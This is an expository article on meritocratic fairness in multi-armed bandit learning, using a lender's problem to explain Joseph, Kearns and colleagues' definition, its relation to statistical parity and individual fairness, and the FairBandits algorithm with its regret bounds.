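# Meritocratic fairness in machine learning

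## Selecting people while still learning who is qualified

Meritocratic fairness requires that an algorithm choosing among people, such as applicants for loans, jobs or university places, never give a less qualified person a better chance of selection than a more qualified one. The rule applies to every decision, including the early ones, when the algorithm has little data and cannot yet tell who is qualified. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) first stated it in *Fairness in Learning*.

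A decision maker who already knew everyone's qualifications could satisfy the rule by always picking the best candidate. Nearly all of the technical difficulty comes from having to learn who the best candidates are through one's own past choices.

### The lender's problem

Suppose a lender receives several loan applications every day, one from each of k groups, and has money for one loan. The groups may be ethnic groups, regions or any other division of the population. The lender eventually sees whether the applicant it picks repays, but it never finds out whether the others would have. *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) uses this example throughout. One loan a day and one applicant per group are simplifications, and the paper's results hold without them, with slightly weaker guarantees.

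Researchers call this a bandit problem. The chooser repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay differently. The original application was the design of medical trials that produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

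Each option is called an arm. For the lender, each arm is a group, and choosing an arm means lending to that day's applicant from that group. The reward is what the lender gets from its choice, say 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. A person's quality is the expected reward from choosing that person, which here is the probability of repayment.

In the simplest version, all members of a group have the same quality, as if a loan officer had sorted the applicants into k classes and could not tell the members of a class apart. Usually, though, a lender reads each application before deciding, and its contents (income, employment history, education) are the context. Each group j has its own function fⱼ, unknown to the lender, that turns a context x into a quality fⱼ(x). Joseph and colleagues let these functions differ between groups because using one function for everyone can be unfair. A college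 degree may predict repayment well in the population at large but poorly in a group whose members mostly grew up with little money, where a steady job is a better predictor. A lender with one formula for everyone would then turn down creditworthy members of that group because they had not gone to college.

Regret measures how far the lender's choices fall short of always choosing the best applicant. Let bₜ be the quality of the best applicant on day t and qₜ the quality of the applicant the lender chose. Regret after T days is the sum of the differences bₜ − qₜ over all T days, and theorists usually study its expected value. If the best applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying and the lender picks one with a 72 percent chance, regret grows by 0.08. Regret keeps growing by about the same amount each day if the lender always picks at random, but its daily average falls towards zero if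 the lender learns to choose better applicants.

### Why the standard method favors the unknown

Always lending to the group with the best repayment record so far can fail badly. If the first two borrowers from a group happen to default, the lender may never lend to that group again, and so may never discover that its members are very likely to repay. The lender therefore needs some exploration, which means choosing an option to learn about it, even if another currently looks better.

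A crude way to explore is to try every arm a fixed number of times and then keep choosing the one that did best. Slivkins shows that the regret of this method grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, while methods that adjust their exploration to the results achieve roughly √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 10,000 for the crude method and 1,000 for the adaptive ones.

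The best-known adaptive method is UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which grew out of work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. For each arm, it keeps a confidence interval, a range that contains the arm's true quality with high probability. The interval is centered on the arm's average observed reward and extends √(2 ln T / n) to either side, where n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the arm. The interval narrows as n grows. In each round, UCB picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end.

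In an invented example, a lender plans 10,000 loans and adopts UCB after the first 5,500. Of these, 5,000 went to group A, where 80 percent of borrowers repaid, and 500 went to group B, where 72 percent did. The interval for A runs from about 74 to 86 percent, while the interval for B, with a tenth of the data, runs from about 53 to 91 percent. Under UCB, the lender therefore lends to B, despite its lower repayment rate. If that rate stays at 72 percent, the lender will make about 430 more loans to B before the top of B's interval drops below the top of A's. After that, it will lend mostly to A.

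A wide interval gives a little-known arm extra height, which works as a bonus for uncertainty. Slivkins explains that an interval can reach high because the arm has done well or because the lender knows little about it, and either is a good reason to try it. The bonus also does no lasting damage as long as every interval contains its arm's true quality. The top of the best arm's interval is then at or above that arm's true quality, and UCB picks the arm whose interval reaches highest, so the loss in that round is no larger than the full width of the chosen arm's interval. A large loss is possible only while that interval is wide, and each time the arm is chosen, its interval narrows. In the example, if the observed rates are the true ones, the detour through group B leaves the lender with about 34 fewer repaid loans out of 10,000. UCB remains a standard building block. *Statistical Foundations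 of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for bandits and then presents a version for the harder case in which each choice also changes the situation that follows.

This exploration can be unfair to applicants. On each of those 430 occasions, an applicant from A with an 80 percent chance of repaying is certain to lose to one from B with a 72 percent chance. Joseph and colleagues write in the Rawlsian draft that this kind of exploration favors uncertainty over quality. The algorithm can also be unfair in rounds where it just uses what it has learned, if it has misjudged who is best. The bonus for the little-known group comes from the lender's ignorance and shrinks as the lender learns, whatever the group's situation, though one might welcome it when that group is a disadvantaged minority.

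The problem also arises outside lending. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) note that a court learns whether a prisoner will reoffend only by releasing him, and a doctor learns whether a drug works only on the patients who get it. They ask when the burden of exploration falls mainly on one part of the population. They also ask how much learning slows down if it is immoral to give a patient a treatment one believes is inferior, and whether the delay causes other kinds of unfairness.

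### Three ideas of fairness in 2016

Most work on fair algorithms at the time studied the simpler case where an algorithm learns once from a fixed dataset and then classifies people. Three ideas from that work form the background to meritocratic fairness.

Statistical parity means equal selection rates across groups, so a lender that accepts 30 percent of the applicants from one group must accept 30 percent from every other. Anyone with a record of the decisions and of group membership can check it, without assumptions about the data. But where groups differ in how often their members repay, a lender with perfect foresight would violate parity by lending to exactly the people who will repay. Parity also doesn't specify who within a group should get the loan. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, mention firms that apparently interview enough minority candidates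 to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones, which parity allows. It would also allow a malicious firm to pick unqualified members of the group on purpose, to build a case against hiring from it later.

The second idea is "equality of opportunity", which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It is a narrow statistical condition that doesn't cover schooling, upbringing or the other things the phrase usually brings to mind. Among people who would repay, the lender must accept the same share in every group, which means the true positive rates must be equal. If group A contains 1,000 such people and group B contains 100, a lender that accepts 800 from A must accept 80 from B. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly and lent accordingly would always satisfy the condition, which removes one of the objections to parity.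 A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires that people who would default get loans at the same rate in every group.

Hardt and colleagues calculated what these conditions would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on applicants with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. A single score threshold for all races gave it 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted qualified much less often than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity, with a separate threshold for each race, kept 92.8 percent of the profit, equalized odds 80.2 percent and statistical parity 69.8 percent. Equal opportunity therefore sacrificed far less profit than parity, at least on these data. But it constrains only group averages, so a lender can refuse someone with a 90 percent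 chance of repaying and accept someone from another group with a 75 percent chance, as long as it accepts the same share of applicants who would repay from each group. It also requires reliable data on outcomes, and a lender that sees only its own loans has none for the people it refused. Hardt and colleagues also prove that no test using only scores, outcomes and group membership can always distinguish a score that draws on race directly from one that draws on a correlated trait such as wealth.

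Individual fairness, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, compares pairs of people instead of group averages. It requires a measure of similarity, a number d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that expresses how different persons x and y are for the task at hand. The algorithm may decide partly by chance, but the probabilities of the various outcomes for x and for y may differ by at most d(x, y). If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Within that limit the lender may pursue its own interests, and a computer can find the best permissible policy efficiently by solving a linear program. The proposal does not specify the measure. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organization would supply it and that the public could debate and revise it, and they call its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.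 The method in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs only a small random sample of the distances, but it protects sufficiently large groups of similar people rather than each pair. Individual fairness also limits how differently the lender may treat two people without specifying which of them should do better. Dwork and colleagues note that one advertiser may be looking for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit.

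Joseph and colleagues regard their rule as closest to individual fairness. They replace the similarity measure with quality, defined as expected reward, so no third party has to design a measure. Unlike similarity, quality also ranks one person above another. But the algorithm starts out not knowing the expected rewards that define fair treatment.

### The papers, 2016 to 2018

Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns, Jamie Morgenstern and Aaron Roth wrote *Fairness in Learning* while all four were at the University of Pennsylvania. A condensed version appeared at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2016. The paper covers bandit problems with and without contexts, and its formal definition uses the plain label "δ-fair", where δ is the small probability with which the guarantee may fail.

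Seth Neel joined the four for the draft of 1 November 2016, titled *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* after the political philosopher John Rawls. The draft describes the first paper as its technical companion. It focuses on the case where quality is a weighted sum of the items in the application, obtains better guarantees for that case, and adds experiments. *Better Fair Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, a short related paper by the same five authors, calls the rule "meritocratic fairness" and extends it to a more general model.

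In 2017, Shahin Jabbari, Joseph, Kearns, Morgenstern and Roth extended the rule to decisions with long-term effects in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. The same year, Kearns, Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu extended it to candidates from groups whose scores are not comparable in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*. The Rawlsian draft, which by then also covered very large pools of candidates, was published in its final form in 2018 as *Meritocratic Fairness for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*. Also in 2018, Chouldechova and Roth wrote that the 2016 rule seems to need strong assumptions about how people's features relate to their quality to be of practical use, and that it remained unclear whether individual notions of fairness could be made practical at all.

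## The definition: a less qualified person is never favored

Each day the lender's algorithm reads k applications and assigns each applicant a probability of getting the loan. Let πᵢ be that probability for the applicant from group i, whose quality is fᵢ(xᵢ). Joseph and colleagues call an algorithm δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the history, it meets this condition in every round and for every pair of arms i and j:

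πᵢ > πⱼ only if fᵢ(xᵢ) > fⱼ(xⱼ)

One applicant may have a better chance of being chosen than another only if that applicant really is better. The history is the record of all applications, choices and repayments so far. The guarantee must hold for any sequence of applications and any quality functions in the class the designer has assumed, such as all weighted sums of the items in an application.

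One applicant may have a better chance than another only if they are better qualified, but the condition allows a better applicant and a worse one to have the same chance. Two equally good applicants must have the same chance, because neither may be favored over the other.

### What each clause does

The condition concerns probabilities, so the lender can comply even when the worse applicant gets the loan. If it tosses a fair coin between an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying and one with a 72 percent chance, each has a probability of one half of getting the loan, and the lender complies whoever wins. An algorithm that uses no randomness gives one applicant a probability of 1 and everyone else 0, so it complies only if the person it picks is strictly better than all the others.

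Quality means true quality, so favoring a worse applicant breaks the rule even if the lender's data made that applicant look better. This is demanding, but a rule about estimated quality would prohibit very little. A lender that stops lending to a group after two defaults would satisfy it, because it still picks the applicant with the highest estimate every day.

The rule applies to every pair of applicants, including those who are unlikely to get the loan. Suppose three applicants have qualities of 80, 50 and 40 percent, and the algorithm gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 of getting the loan. The algorithm favors the best applicant, but it still breaks the rule because the weakest applicant has a better chance than the middle one.

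The δ allows for misleading data, such as a long run of bad luck among good borrowers. It limits the probability that the algorithm is ever unfair, not the share of applicants it may treat unfairly. If many lenders ran the algorithm independently with δ = 0.05, at least 95 percent of them could expect no unfair round from the first loan to the last. The rest would have no guarantee, and the unfairness could last for the whole run and fall on one group. A lender runs its algorithm only once and can't tell which case it is in. It can choose a smaller δ, but it then needs more data before it may prefer anyone.

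### The version without groups

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, drop the simplifications of one applicant per group and one loan a day. On day t a set Cₜ of applicants arrives, in any number and from any mixture of groups. Each applicant is a list x of d numbers, and quality is the weighted sum ⟨β, x⟩ = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with one unknown set of weights β for everyone. Let πₜ(x) be the probability that x is among the people the algorithm selects. The algorithm is "weakly meritocratic" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every two applicants x and x′ in Cₜ,

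if ⟨β, x⟩ ≥ ⟨β, x′⟩, then πₜ(x) ≥ πₜ(x′).

Logically, this is the 2016 condition stated in reverse, except that it also covers pairs of applicants from the same group. An algorithm that satisfies it is therefore fair between the members of any groups defined later, and it needs no record of who belongs to which group. The condition can easily be loosened to cover only pairs from different groups, or only pairs in which the better applicant belongs to a particular group.

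A single set of weights can still count a college degree differently for each group, which is what separate functions were meant to do. The lender makes each applicant's list of entries k times as long, with one block for each group, and puts zeros in every block except the one for the applicant's own group. The application then has to show the applicant's group.

The new version also lets the lender choose several applicants at once, or as many as it likes. A lender with unlimited funds can comply without a lottery by accepting everyone above some level of quality, because the rule then only forbids accepting one applicant while rejecting an equally good or better one on the same day.

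The drafts differ slightly on ties. In the Rawlsian draft, Joseph and colleagues require only that a better applicant have at least as good a chance as a worse one. A lender could then always choose the same one of two equally good applicants, which the 2016 and 2018 definitions both forbid.

The 2016 paper also mentions a weaker rule, which requires only that equally good applicants have equal chances. It amounts to individual fairness with a distance of 0 between people of equal quality and 1 between all others. Under this rule, a lender that knew everyone's quality could pick the worst applicant every day, as long as it chose at random among any who tied for worst. Joseph and colleagues think the full definition better captures fair treatment, but all of their results also hold for the weaker rule, including the proofs of what no fair algorithm can do. Treating equals equally is therefore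 enough to make learning hard, because a lender with limited data can't distinguish two equally good applicants from two who differ slightly.

### The rule applied to loans

If two applicants both have an 80 percent chance of repaying, the lender must give them the same chance of a loan. Self-interest gives it no reason to do so, because it could choose the same applicant every time with zero regret. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, stress that large differences in treatment can build up between tied or nearly tied candidates with little effect on regret. But if the lender knows that the second applicant's chance of repaying is even slightly lower, say 79.9 percent, it may give the first applicant every loan.

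In the UCB example from the previous section, the roughly 430 extra loans to group B violate the definition, because A's applicant was better every time. If B's true repayment rate were 85 percent instead of 72, the same choices would comply. The lender can't know which rate is the true one, and a δ-fair algorithm must be fair in both cases, so on this evidence it must give the two applicants equal chances. The share of UCB's decisions that are unfair shrinks towards zero over time. But Joseph and colleagues point out that the number of people it passes over for someone less qualified can still be large, and that some parts of the population can suffer this far more often than others.

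The rule protects a strong applicant from a group that is weaker on average. Suppose applicants from group A repay 80 percent of the time and applicants from group B 60 percent, but on one day A's applicant has a 75 percent chance of repaying and B's has an 85 percent chance. A lender that goes by group averages picks A's applicant and breaks the rule. However, the rule doesn't guarantee group B any share of the loans. If B's applicant is better on one day in ten, a lender that always picks the better applicant follows the rule and makes a tenth of its loans to B.

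The definition compares only people who apply on the same day. Suppose that on Monday a lender chooses an applicant with a 60 percent chance of repaying over one with a 50 percent chance, and on Tuesday it chooses a 95 percent applicant over a 90 percent one. This doesn't violate the definition, even though the person refused on Tuesday is much more likely to repay than the person accepted on Monday. An applicant's chance of getting a loan can also change as the lender learns. In its first week, it may have to draw lots between an 80 percent applicant and a 72 percent one because it can't yet tell who is more likely to repay, which gives each an even chance. A year later, faced with two applicants just like them, it may be able to choose the better one with certainty.

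Zhang and Wang extend the 2016 rule, which covers only the contexts that come up, to those that could have come up but didn't. In their main example, a video platform chooses which creator's work to show to each viewer. The creators are the arms, the viewer is the context, and a creator's quality depends on who is watching. Zhang and Wang require that in every round the algorithm would have treated the creators fairly whatever kind of viewer had arrived. But they compare creators only for the same viewer, so a rule of this kind would not help Tuesday's rejected applicant.

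### A minimal guarantee

A lender that chooses among all applicants by lottery every day satisfies the definition. Each of the k applicants has a 1/k probability of being chosen, so no less qualified applicant is favored, and the lender needs no data. The definition allows this even when one applicant is almost sure to repay and another is almost sure to default.

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017) criticizes the rule on this ground and for the opposite extreme, that a group with a tiny advantage may receive everything. If A's applicants always have a 51 percent chance of repaying and B's a 50 percent chance, the rule lets a lender that knows this lend only to A. Yet if repayments are independent, on about a quarter of days (0.49 × 0.50 = 0.245) A's borrower will default when B's would have repaid.

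The authors call the rule "weakly meritocratic" because it forbids favoring the worse option but doesn't require favoring the better one. They consider it necessary for fairness but not sufficient. In the preprint of *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) describe how a hostile decision maker could follow the rule and still discriminate, by choosing group A's candidate whenever that candidate is better and drawing lots whenever group B's is better. They call this "conditional discrimination". Suppose a lender makes one loan a day for 1,000 days, and each group has the better applicant on 500 of them. A gets the loan on all 500 of its good days and on about 250 of B's, so A ends up with about 750 loans and B with about 250, even though the lender never breaks the rule.

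A lender can discriminate in this way only after it has learned which applicant is better, and doing so loses it money. On each day when B is the better applicant, it gives up, on average, half the difference in quality between the two. An algorithm designed for low regret would therefore not continue to discriminate if the differences were substantial. But this protection depends on the lender's interest in profit, and a lender willing to lose money in order to discriminate can still satisfy the rule.

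The rule's weakness is useful for theory, because a proof that no algorithm can learn quickly under it would also apply to any stricter rule that includes it. For the same reason, a proof that some algorithm satisfies the rule is a weaker result.

### Parity, similarity and merit

A hypothetical example shows how the rule differs from statistical parity and individual fairness. Each day, one applicant from group A and one from group B compete for a single loan. The better applicant always has an 80 percent chance of repaying and the other a 72 percent chance, and the lender knows which is which. The better applicant comes from A on 70 percent of days. If individual fairness measures the distance between two people as the difference in their chances of repaying, the distance here is 0.08, so the applicants' chances of getting the loan may differ by at most eight percentage points.

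| The lender's policy | Percentage of loans to A and B | Meritocratic fairness | Statistical parity | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw lots every day | 50 and 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Always pick the better applicant | 70 and 30 | yes | no | no |
| Pick A when A is better, draw lots when B is | 85 and 15 | yes | no | no |
| Alternate between A and B | 50 and 50 | no | yes | no |
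| Give the worse applicant a 52 percent chance | 49 and 51 | no | narrowly missed | yes |

Parity and meritocratic fairness are independent. A lender that alternates between the groups achieves perfect parity while turning down the better applicant about half the time. Meritocratic fairness is more closely related to individual fairness, and *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) lists it as one of the two branches of individual fairness, alongside Dwork and colleagues' proposal. But the policy in the last row of the table satisfies individual fairness and still slightly favors the worse applicant every day.

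*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four candidates for two places. Their scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and any two candidates' chances of selection may differ by no more than their scores do. The best permissible policy adds 0.025 to each score, giving chances of 0.125, 0.325, 0.625 and 0.925. The expected total score of the people selected is then 1.3175. Taking the top two would give 1.5, but the candidates with scores of 0.3 and 0.6 would have chances of 0 and 1, and the permitted difference is only 0.3. If the scores are true qualities, both policies satisfy the meritocratic rule.

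Some designers want the gradual version for practical reasons. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a lottery in which a candidate's chance of selection rises linearly with estimated quality until it reaches 1. The design is partly meant to keep a small change in one review from deciding whether a candidate is selected, as it can when selectors take the top few. Meritocratic fairness doesn't prevent such outcomes, because it doesn't limit how much a small advantage may count.

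### Why the conflict lies in learning

In the example with four candidates, individual fairness lowers the expected total score from 1.5 to 1.3175, even though the selectors know every score. Meritocratic fairness causes no such loss when the scores are known. The selectors can choose at random among the m applicants who tie for the highest quality, giving each a chance of 1/m and everyone else none. This policy maximizes expected reward, so its regret is zero. It also satisfies meritocratic fairness, because one applicant has a better chance than another only if they are strictly better.

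Dwork and colleagues assume that the designer knows the measure of similarity, so their constraint matters only where it conflicts with what the designer wants. The meritocratic constraint fits the lender's aim, which is to end up choosing the best applicant every day. Even so, Joseph and colleagues prove that the constraint slows learning, mildly for some problems and severely for others. The lender may not favor anyone until it has enough evidence that this person is better, so a lender without any data can comply only by giving every applicant the same chance.

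### Why no round is exempt

In the Rawlsian draft, Joseph and colleagues reject a limit on the number of unfair decisions, although it would be easier to meet than a ban. With a limit of one percent over 10,000 loans, all 100 permitted unfair decisions could fall on the same few people. The draft's example is an algorithm that prefers less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists whenever the two compete. If they seldom compete, the algorithm stays within the limit while treating those women unfairly every time. Zhang and Wang cover every kind of viewer for a similar reason, since an average can hide violations that are concentrated in rare cases.

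The algorithm learns from real applicants, and although its early mistakes may help it make good decisions later, the people it wrongly refuses gain nothing from that. Jabbari and colleagues warn that excusing unfairness during learning may mean treating these people very badly, especially when learning is long or never ends. Many commercial systems keep updating for as long as they are in use, so for them an exemption during learning would have no natural end. Jabbari and colleagues do accept a different relaxation, which lets an algorithm favor someone who is only slightly worse and so limits how serious a violation can be, whoever it affects.

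The argument is convincing against a rule that allows a limited number of unfair decisions, no matter whom they affect. It applies less clearly to a rule that also limits unfair decisions within each small group, although someone would then have to decide which groups count.

### Does true quality exist, and can a lender learn it?

The definition rests on the quantity fᵢ(xᵢ). In slides for a talk in November 2016, Joseph and colleagues describe it as an inherent quality of each individual that entitles the person to the loan. Mathematically, though, it is only an average, the expected reward from people in group i who submit application x, so it depends on what the application asks. Suppose a class of applicants repays 80 percent of the time, and the lender starts asking about past rent payments. Half of the class turns out to have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the other half a 65 percent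 chance. Before the new question, they all counted as equally qualified and had a right to equal chances of getting a loan. Afterwards, the lender may favor the first half every time, even though the applicants themselves haven't changed. The definition doesn't determine which questions the lender should ask.

The lender must also be able to learn this average. Few applications are exactly alike, so the lender has to draw conclusions about a new applicant from past borrowers who differ in many ways. Ordinary prediction can tolerate large errors about a few unusual people if it is accurate on the whole, but a rule that must hold for every pair in every round can't. The usual remedy is to assume that the quality function has a particular form, such as a weighted sum of features. If that assumption is wrong, the confidence intervals may miss the true qualities, and the proof of fairness no longer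 applies. Joseph and colleagues say that they assume an accurate mapping from features to true quality and don't promise to correct for biased data or past injustice.

Sellers and video creators also have reasons to inflate the ratings a platform learns from. Zhang and Wang prove that a small amount of such manipulation can cause unfair decisions throughout an algorithm's run while barely affecting regret, so a platform that monitors only its earnings might never notice.

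Roth, who helped devise the 2016 rule, shares the doubts about its assumptions. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, the version of his report with Chouldechova published in *Communications of the ACM*, keeps their sceptical verdict on the rule's practicality. An auditor can check parity from a lender's files, but checking the meritocratic rule would require knowing the true quality of every applicant, including those who never got a loan.

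Chouldechova and Roth see more promise in a compromise that applies statistical conditions to very many overlapping subgroups, such as every combination of race, sex and age. This doesn't require a measure of similarity or an assumption about how features relate to quality. The conditions still hold only on average within each group, though the groups are much smaller, and someone has to choose which attributes define them.

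## Treating people alike until the evidence separates them

A fair algorithm has no data at first, so it has to start by choosing applicants by lottery. It then has to move to choosing the best applicant without making an unfair decision along the way. Joseph and colleagues write in the Rawlsian draft that much of the technical difficulty lies in making this move quickly.

The problem is simplest when all members of a group have the same quality, because there are then only k fixed numbers to learn, one for each group. In the 2016 paper, Joseph and colleagues solve this case with an algorithm called FairBandits. It keeps the same kind of confidence intervals as UCB but uses them to decide which groups it may treat differently.

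### How FairBandits works

Before the first loan, every group's interval runs from 0 to 1, because the lender knows nothing. After the nth loan to a group, made in round t, the algorithm sets that group's interval to its repayment rate so far, plus or minus

√( ln(π²t²/3δ) / 2n ).

Here π is the number 3.14, not a probability of selection, and δ is again the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The intervals narrow slowly. With three groups and δ = 0.05, each group needs about 130 borrowers before its interval shrinks to 25 percentage points on either side of the repayment rate.

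The algorithm also keeps an active set, which is the list of groups that can still get loans. At the start it contains all k groups. Each round then has five steps:

1. Find the active group whose interval has the highest upper end. (UCB would simply lend to this group.)
2. Link every pair of active groups whose intervals overlap.
3. Keep in the active set only the groups that a sequence of links connects to the group found in step 1, and remove all others permanently. The groups that stay are chained to that group, even if their own intervals lie far below its interval.
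4. Draw one of the remaining groups at random, with equal chances, and lend to its applicant.
5. Record whether the borrower repays, and update that group's interval.

### An example with three groups

Suppose a lender has three groups, A, B and C, and looks at its intervals twice, with a long series of loans in between.

| Group | Earlier interval | Chance of the loan | Later interval | Chance of the loan |
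|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 to 0.80 | 1/3 | 0.67 to 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 to 0.66 | 1/3 | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0 |
| C | 0.38 to 0.54 | 1/3 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0 |

On the earlier date, the intervals of A and C don't overlap, so the lender can be confident that A's applicants are better than C's. It still has to give them the same chance, because B's interval overlaps both of the others. A and B might both have a quality of 0.64, or B and C might both have a quality of 0.52. The rule requires equal chances for equal quality, and the lender can't rule out either case, so A's chance must equal B's and B's must equal C's. By the later date no intervals overlap, and the lender may give every loan to A.

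The lender could not fairly drop even C on the earlier date. Successive Elimination, a standard method that Slivkins describes, would drop it. The method tries all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm as soon as another arm's interval lies entirely above its own. Choosing among the remaining arms by lottery instead of in turn would not be enough to make the method fair. If B's true quality is 0.51 and C's is 0.53, dropping C leaves its applicants with no chance of a loan, while slightly less qualified applicants from B have an even chance.

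Zhang and Wang meet the same difficulty in their video platform problem. If only reward matters, an algorithm can drop an arm once it knows the arm isn't the best, but that doesn't show how the arm compares with the other suboptimal arms. With two arms this difficulty disappears, because knowing which arm is worse settles the ranking. Zhang and Wang prove that for two arms, under their assumptions, an existing algorithm designed only for low regret is already fair.

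The delay reduces the number of repaid loans. FairBandits updates its intervals after every loan, so it would not have waited for the later date in the table. If the repayment rates stayed at 0.71, 0.58 and 0.46 and δ is 0.05, A's interval would separate from B's after about 7,900 loans. The algorithm would then drop B and C together, although the lender still could not tell which of them is better. Until then, the lender would choose at random and have about 1,000 fewer repaid loans than if it had lent only to A. With the same intervals, an algorithm that dropped C as soon as A was clearly better than C would have just under 500 fewer repaid loans than lending only to A.

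Part of this delay comes from the choice of test. Comparing two repayment rates directly can detect a difference while their separate intervals still overlap, and needs only about half as many observations. That would shorten the lottery in the example, but the lower bound below shows that such refinements can't remove the dependence on the number of groups.

### Why the result is fair

We assume for now that every interval always contains its group's true quality. In any round, all active groups have the same chance of being chosen and removed groups have none, so the algorithm treats two people differently only when one is from an active group and the other is from a removed group.

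The intervals in a chain overlap, so together they cover an unbroken range of values. The top of this range is the highest upper end of any interval, so a group outside the chain, whose interval doesn't touch the range, must lie entirely below it. That group's true quality is strictly lower than that of every group in the chain. The active set never grows, so every group still active today was in the chain when the other group left. Whenever the algorithm favors one applicant over another, the favored applicant is therefore better.

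This argument doesn't require the lender to rank the removed groups, since they all have a probability of zero and none is favored over another. It also doesn't matter if A's interval later drifts down until it overlaps the interval B had when it was removed. If both intervals were correct when they separated, A was better than B, and it still is because the qualities don't change.

The assumption that all intervals are correct can fail, but the formula for their width keeps the risk small. Joseph and colleagues allow an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²) in round t. With δ = 0.05, this is about 3 percent in the first round and 0.03 percent in the tenth. These allowances sum to δ over an unlimited number of rounds, so the lender doesn't need to decide in advance how long to run the algorithm.

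If a failed interval leads the lender to remove a group wrongly, the lender permanently stops lending to that group. It then collects no more data on the group and never discovers the mistake, so every later applicant from the group is harmed.

Permanently removing a group also makes sense only if the groups' qualities stay fixed. If a group's repayment rate can rise over the years, old evidence can't justify excluding it now. *A Regret bound for Non-stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2020) uses an algorithm that draws from all k groups in a small fraction of rounds and only from the active ones in the rest. If that fraction is 1 percent and there are ten groups, each inactive group has a 0.1 percent chance of the loan. The inactive groups still have equal chances, none higher than an active group's, and the lender keeps receiving data that can make a group active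 again.

### How much the lottery costs

The regret of FairBandits follows from two quantities, the width of the intervals and the length of the chain.

An active group has been active in every earlier round, with at least a 1/k chance of receiving a loan each time. By round t it has received about t/k loans, with some random variation. An interval based on n loans has a width of roughly 1/√n, so the intervals in round t are about √(k/t) wide, ignoring constants and logarithms.

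The best group is always in the chain as long as the intervals are correct. In the worst case the chain contains all k groups, with each interval just touching the next. The best and worst groups in it can then be up to k interval widths apart, so the loss in round t is at most about k√(k/t). Adding this up over T rounds gives

k√k × (1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≈ 2k√k × √T = 2√(k³T).

Joseph and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order √(k³T ln(Tk/δ)) if δ is below 1/√T. They need δ to be this small because the loss can be large when the intervals fail.

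Slivkins shows that Successive Elimination, which doesn't follow the fairness rule, has a regret of about √(kT), again up to logarithms. Its intervals are about as wide as the fair algorithm's, but an arm can stay in play only while its own interval overlaps the best arm's, so it can be only one or two widths worse. Under the fairness rule, a chain of overlapping intervals can keep an arm in play that is as many as k widths worse, which multiplies the guaranteed regret by about k.

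For ten groups and 100,000 loans, the two formulas give total losses of 10,000 under the rule and 1,000 without it, or averages of 0.1 and 0.01 per loan. After only 1,000 loans, the bound under the rule gives an average loss of 1, which guarantees nothing because a lender can't lose more than one repayment per loan. In general, the average loss is about √(k³/T) under the rule and √(k/T) without it, so it becomes small only once T is well above k³ in the first case and k in the second. Ignoring constants, these thresholds are 1,000 and 10 rounds for ten groups, and 8 and 2 rounds for two groups.

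Regret grows with √T whether or not an algorithm follows the rule, and no algorithm can do better than √(kT) on every problem. If the best group leads by a known margin, the regret of ordinary algorithms grows only with the logarithm of T, and Joseph and colleagues remark that they could prove a logarithmic bound for fair ones under similar assumptions.

### Why no fair algorithm avoids the cube

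Joseph and colleagues admit that FairBandits looks overcautious, but they prove that no fair algorithm can shorten its lottery by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For every k, there are problems on which any fair algorithm loses a constant amount per round for at least about k³ ln(1/δ) rounds.

The proof uses a list of possible qualities that starts just above 1/3 and increases in steps of 1/(3k), where k is the number of groups. A coin toss decides whether group i has the quality at position i or i + 1 on the list. With ten groups, the steps are 3.3 percentage points. Group 1 has a repayment rate of 36.7 or 40 percent, group 2 has 40 or 43.3 percent, and so on up to group 10, with 66.7 or 70 percent. Neighboring groups have one possible quality in common, and each has it with probability 1/2, so they are equally good with probability 1/4.

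If the algorithm gives some groups a better chance than others, at least one pair of neighbors must have different chances, because if all neighbors had equal chances, every group would have the same chance. This is unfair if both neighbors are on their shared rung. The algorithm must therefore keep drawing lots among all k groups until the loan records make it very unlikely that those two are equal.

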